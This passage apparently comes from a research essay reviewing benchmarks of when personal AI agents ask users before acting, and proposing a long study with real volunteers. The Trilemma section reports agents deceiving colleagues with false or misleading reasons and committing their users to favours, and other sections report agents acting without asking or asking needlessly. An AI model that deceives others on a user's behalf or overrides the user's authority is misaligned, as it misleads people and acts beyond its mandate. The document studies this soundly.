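Ning and colleagues then added a step in which the agent had to look for open questions before it started. For Claude Sonnet 5, recall rose from 26% to 85% and precision fell from 60% to 43%. By the Ask-F1 formula, its score would rise from about 0.36 to 0.57, although more than half of its requests were now unnecessary. It also completed 54% of tasks, up from 39%.

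Giving the agents more of the user's history cut needless questions but didn't help them notice what was still missing. For one model, Qwen 3.8-27B, recall fell from 34% with no history to 21% with all of it. A personal agent with years of its user's history could therefore ask less often even when it should.

Each of these gaps has a correct answer that the user already knows. Maya knows how many people are coming to dinner, but she may not know whether she wants the launch.

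### Which details change the decision

An agent that has all the facts may still need to ask, because the user hasn't authorised the action. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests this with 156 short scenarios, each containing an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. The scenarios include 48 matched pairs that are supposed to differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, what is at stake, whether the action can be undone, or whether other people will see the result. For example, one pair contrasts moving a thumbnail to the Trash with deleting it permanently.

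Ten models judged each scenario five times, and three computer-science students also labelled each one. The models chose the students' majority answer 50.6% to 73.4% of the time.

Pochampally then wrote a crude keyword rule. Under it, an agent asks for information if the text contains one of 15 phrases that suggest something is missing, asks for permission if one of 14 risky words appears outside the instruction, and otherwise acts. The rule's decisions matched the students' 69.1% of the time, more often than those of eight of the ten models. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, while the models responded as intended in 22 to 34 of them.

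The rule wasn't a fair competitor, because Pochampally wrote it after seeing the scenarios, to show that an agent could score well without responding to what matters. But the problem also affects real models. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students most often, but raising the stakes didn't change how often it acted in any of the 12 pairs about stakes. An agent that asked whenever it saw the word "father" could also do well on a small test, because it would ask about the launch, but it would needlessly ask about his groceries too.

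The pairs show which features moved the models and the students:

| Change within the pair | Fall in the models' rate of acting | Fall in the students' majority for acting |
|---|---|---|
| The user did not request the action | 78 to 100 points | 8 points |
| A mistake would cost more | 0 to 65 points | 10 points |
| The action cannot be undone | 17 to 63 points | 10 points |
| Other people will see the result | −2 to 17 points | 0 points |

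Each non-zero figure for the students reflects a net change of only one pair, so those figures are very rough. But the students' votes shifted in the intended direction in only 20 of the 48 pairs, fewer than for any of the models, so a model that responds to more pairs isn't necessarily closer to what people want. Pochampally also found that 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed.

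Reversibility and stakes also matter in value conflicts, but DelegationBench doesn't vary whether someone close to the user would take the choice personally or whether reasonable people would disagree about it. So a model could respond to every pair in the benchmark and still accept the launch without asking the user.

### Asking less when acting

A result from one prompt is weak evidence about an agent, because the way a tester presents the question can change the result. Pochampally presented 48 of the scenarios in five equivalent ways, for example with the options in a different order or with no options listed. Across models, the largest change in how often a model chose to act ranged from 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B.

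The models also asked less when they had to do the work themselves. Pochampally turned the same 48 scenarios into tasks with 15 simulated tools and let the model send the user a question at any point. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Asked when judging a proposed action | Asked when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
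| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |

The other five models also asked less. Pochampally can't tell why, because the two settings differed in several ways. When acting, the models didn't see the proposed action, used a different answer format and received no reminder about permission. Some of the drop may be harmless, since a model that chooses its own action can choose a safer one. But a real agent works under conditions closer to the second setting, so testing it only with the question "should the agent proceed?" probably makes it look more careful than it is.

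Whenever a model asked a question, Pochampally replied, "Yes, go ahead with that action." The models then acted after 117 of 120 simple requests for permission, but after only 65% of questions that offered alternatives and 33% of questions about timing. The lower rates aren't surprising, because "yes" doesn't answer a question like "Would you like to stay or go?" A test of value conflicts needs a user who can choose one of the options, suggest another or ask for more time.

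The models did much better with written rules. When a policy settled whether to act or ask, three of them chose correctly in 97.3% to 100% of cases, with each kind of case weighted equally. Their only errors were six needless questions. This is good evidence for standing rules, but following one doesn't require the judgment an agent needs when no rule applies.

DelegationBench can't show how much real users want an agent to ask. Its scenarios and users are invented. The three students who judged on the users' behalf all had a background in AI, and all three agreed on only 79 of the 156 scenarios. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does, was only moderate, at 0.54 for whether to act and 0.44 for the choice among all four responses.

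### Life decisions in a chat window

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) includes decisions as large as the launch, but only when a user asks for advice. It tested 25 models on six behaviours, including "Defer Important Decisions". In each of the 500 tests of this behaviour, a simulated user asks the model to make an important life decision, says that they will act on the answer, and gives reasons why the model should decide, such as stress. The model starts with 10 points and loses some for each fault in its reply.

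The average score was 39.2%. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5%, Google's 42.5%, Meta's 30.3%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. Models from one company could differ just as widely. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.8% and its GPT-4.1 scored 3.5%. Models typically hesitated, then recommended a course of action anyway. These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones.

A high score isn't clearly good for a personal agent, because the simulated user has asked the model to decide. If Maya has handed over the launch, an agent that keeps returning it to her asks too often. Sturgeon and colleagues assume that a model shouldn't make such a decision after a single message. That assumption is sensible for a chatbot that knows almost nothing about the user, but less so for an agent that has read years of her mail.

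The test also leaves out the hardest part of the agent's task, because the simulated user already knows there is a decision to make. The model doesn't have to identify one, and it can't accept the job on the user's behalf.

People may not agree on the right behaviour either. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate 900 replies across the six behaviours, and agreement between one person's scores and the average of the others was only 0.32 (alpha). Scores from the AI judge, o3, matched the human average more closely, at 0.58, but a judge that predicts the average rater can still be wrong about a particular user.

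### When the agent cannot ask

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) shows what agents do when a user's private wishes clash with a task and the agent can't ask the user. It simulates a company in which four employees have their personal agents divide up some work. Two of the employees, Alice and Carol, have told friends in confidence that they want to avoid a colleague, Bob, because he has harassed them. Either Alice or Carol has to work with him, and the other employees' agents keep asking for reasons.

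Alice's agent can't give her real reason without breaking a confidence. It can invent a reason, refuse to give one, or accept the task with Bob. Alice has told it to handle the matter and "not wait for my approval".

Taraz and colleagues ran the main version ten times with each of seven open-weight models. Each of the 70 runs had one agent acting for Alice and one for Carol. Of the 140 agents, 135 tried to avoid Bob. Of those, 41 made false claims, such as that their user was well prepared for the other task, and another 66 misled people by presenting something true as the real reason when it wasn't. Only 16 runs ended with all the work properly assigned, because usually neither agent gave way.

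Stricter instructions about confidentiality protected the secret but didn't make the agents more honest:

| Instruction about confidentiality | Agents that revealed the wish to avoid Bob | Agents that deceived nobody |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 38% |
| Moderate | 29% | 20% |
| Strong | 1% | 21% |

Across the seven models and two closed ones, 31 of 180 agents also offered the other employee a favour that their own user would have to do.

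Alice would probably want to make these choices herself. She might prefer to tell the manager about Bob, or to put up with him for two weeks, but she is unlikely to want her agent to lie about her skills in front of her colleagues. Since her agent couldn't ask her, Trilemma shows what can happen after an agent settles such a conflict alone, but not whether it would have asked her if it could. A version in which Alice could answer messages would test that. All the results so far come from a single story, so the rates may not apply elsewhere.

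### The nearest tests of conflict within one person

Studies of models' values include conflicts like Maya's, but they usually make the model choose, so they can't show whether it would have asked the user. Chen and colleagues allowed only two answers, Zhang and colleagues demanded an immediate choice in one of their prompts, and *Agent-ValueBench* includes some instructions to follow whichever value ranks highest.

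The closest test is about memory. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents 541 cases in which an invented person's records conflict and nothing in them settles the conflict. A preference may depend on the situation, a habit may keep changing, or two sources may disagree. In each case, the user makes an ordinary request that doesn't mention the conflict.

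Because these conflicts have no single right answer, two AI judges scored how each model handled them, with up to 4 points on each of five scales. No model averaged as much as 15 out of 20, even when it received all the relevant records. Every model scored lowest on seeking clarification. When a person's habit kept changing, the models scored over 3.5 for sticking to the records but less than 0.7 for asking a useful question. They could describe the person's changes of mind accurately and still give firm advice.

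Memory software made things worse by losing information about some conflicts. The four systems that Yang and colleagues tried preserved the whole conflict in 46% to 92% of cases when they extracted records from long conversations. A test that gives the agent a ready-made list of facts skips this step, in which Maya's promise to her father could be lost.

Even here, the missing information is usually a fact, such as which situation the user is in. The models also only wrote replies, so a poor answer had no consequences. If Maya's agent knew every fact about the launch, most of the uncertainty that Yang and colleagues study would be gone, but her values would still conflict.

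Two other tests cover parts of the problem. *AcCoRD* (2026) tests whether an agent that can't satisfy all of a user's preferences finds out which ones the user is flexible about. This is close to asking Maya what she would give up, except that the simulated user already has an answer. *SimGuide* (2026) gives each of nine invented users two to five contexts, and a plan that suits one context can violate another. But the active context determines the correct plan for each of its 47 tasks.

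These tests mostly measure whether an agent notices a missing fact, has permission, gives suitable advice or knows which preference applies. None measures whether an agent that has all the facts and can act will ask a real user to choose between two things they care about.

### A test with real users

Such a test could follow 100 volunteers for eight weeks while they use a personal agent with their own calendars and email. It would need five elements, each with its own cost.

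The test would use cases from real life. The agent's log leaves out conflicts the agent never noticed, so volunteers would also keep a short diary of choices in which two things they cared about conflicted. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) offers a smaller precedent, with scenarios based on real reports from Reddit and participants' accounts of their own agents' failures.

The main drawback is the loss of privacy. Maya can agree to share her mail, but it also contains her father's medical appointments and her manager's plans. The researchers could leave the records on her devices and collect only a description she has approved, but then they couldn't check some of the cases themselves.

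Large conflicts are also rare. If each person faces one the size of the launch four times a year, 100 people will face about 60 in eight weeks. If the agent missed 6 of them, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 20%. A test of this size can identify a bad agent but is too small to rank two good ones.

**The user's own later verdict.** As proposed for the training labels, volunteers would review 20 choices at the end of each week and say which ones they had wanted to make themselves. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) asked 20 students who used a real agent a related question: whether their dissatisfaction came from errors or from the agent exceeding its authority.

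The volunteers should answer away from the agent. As Rahman and colleagues found, talking to a model can briefly change people's priorities.

At half a minute each, the 16,000 verdicts would take the volunteers about 133 hours in total, or ten minutes per person each week. This could tire them and make them read the agent's questions less carefully. A comparison group that gives all its verdicts in the last week would show how large this effect is, though its members would remember less reliably.

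Researchers would create matched pairs by taking some of the real cases and changing one detail, such as whether the choice is permanent. The volunteer would judge whether the agent should ask in each version. Researchers would use only the pairs where that verdict changed to test whether the agent responds to the detail. They also need pairs that differ only in wording, where neither the verdict nor the agent's decision should change.

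If verdicts changed as rarely as the students' votes did in DelegationBench, researchers would need to write 240 pairs to get 100 usable ones. The altered version is also hypothetical, and *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) warns that people's stated preferences may change once they experience an agent's real errors and benefits.

To test the agent's actions rather than its opinions, the researchers would present the pairs in a copy of the user's apps, where the agent could send an acceptance or move a call without affecting anyone. They could adapt the scoring rule from *ClashBench* (2026), which tests agents in conflicts over resources. The rule counts a conflict as escalated only if the agent recognised it, reported it, left the decision to the user and didn't interfere first. In Maya's case, the agent would have to mention both the launch and her promise, and it could thank the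 manager but not accept.

The copied apps take a lot of work to build because other people have to answer messages in them. Automatic scoring also needs human checks. In DelegationBench, a strict program accepted only 600 of 1,011 calls to the proposed tool, while two reviewers who checked a sample estimated that about 95% did what the scenario intended.

A test of whether users stop reading an agent's questions has to run for weeks. Researchers could have the agent ask a randomly chosen half of the volunteers at most two questions a week, not counting reserved decisions, and set no limit for the rest. A day after each answer, they would ask whether the volunteer still stood by it. If volunteers without a limit disowned more of their answers as the weeks passed, and the others did not, the number of questions would be the likely cause.

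Long studies of agents have been much smaller than the proposed test. *HiMe* (2026) followed nine people who used a health agent for two months. *Working Through Representation* (2026) followed seven for three months, and the researchers paid for their agent subscriptions. A 14-day study of a companion agent, *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), shows why a long test is worthwhile. Messages got 4.3% shorter each day, which would make them about 44% shorter by the last day. People may have become more efficient rather than tired, so the proposed test relies on whether participants say they stand by their answers, not on message length. The developer would also have to keep the same model for all eight weeks, since an update could change how often the agent asks.

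### What would count as failure

The researchers should fix the limits before they see any results. These are reasonable starting points:

| Measure | The agent fails if |
|---|---|
| Total loss from missed conflicts and needless questions | A simple rule, such as asking about anything that involves family or more than $500, does as well or better |
| Questions about the wrong thing | Users say that more than one question in five missed what they had to decide |
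| Pairs in which the user's verdict changes | The agent's decision changes correctly in fewer than half |
| Pairs in which only the wording changes | The agent's decision changes in more than one in twenty |
| Answers that users stand by a day later | The share falls by 10 points more without a limit on questions than with one |

The first limit is the least arbitrary, because an agent that does no better than a one-line rule isn't showing any judgment its user needs. The loss should be calculated from the volunteers' ratings of how much each missed choice mattered to them. The other limits are guesses to revise after a pilot study.

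An agent also can't match its user's verdicts more reliably than the user repeats them. The researchers could ask users to judge a tenth of the cases again two weeks later to see how often they agree with themselves. If Maya gives the same answer only 80% of the time, an agent that matches 78% of her verdicts is doing about as well as anyone could expect.
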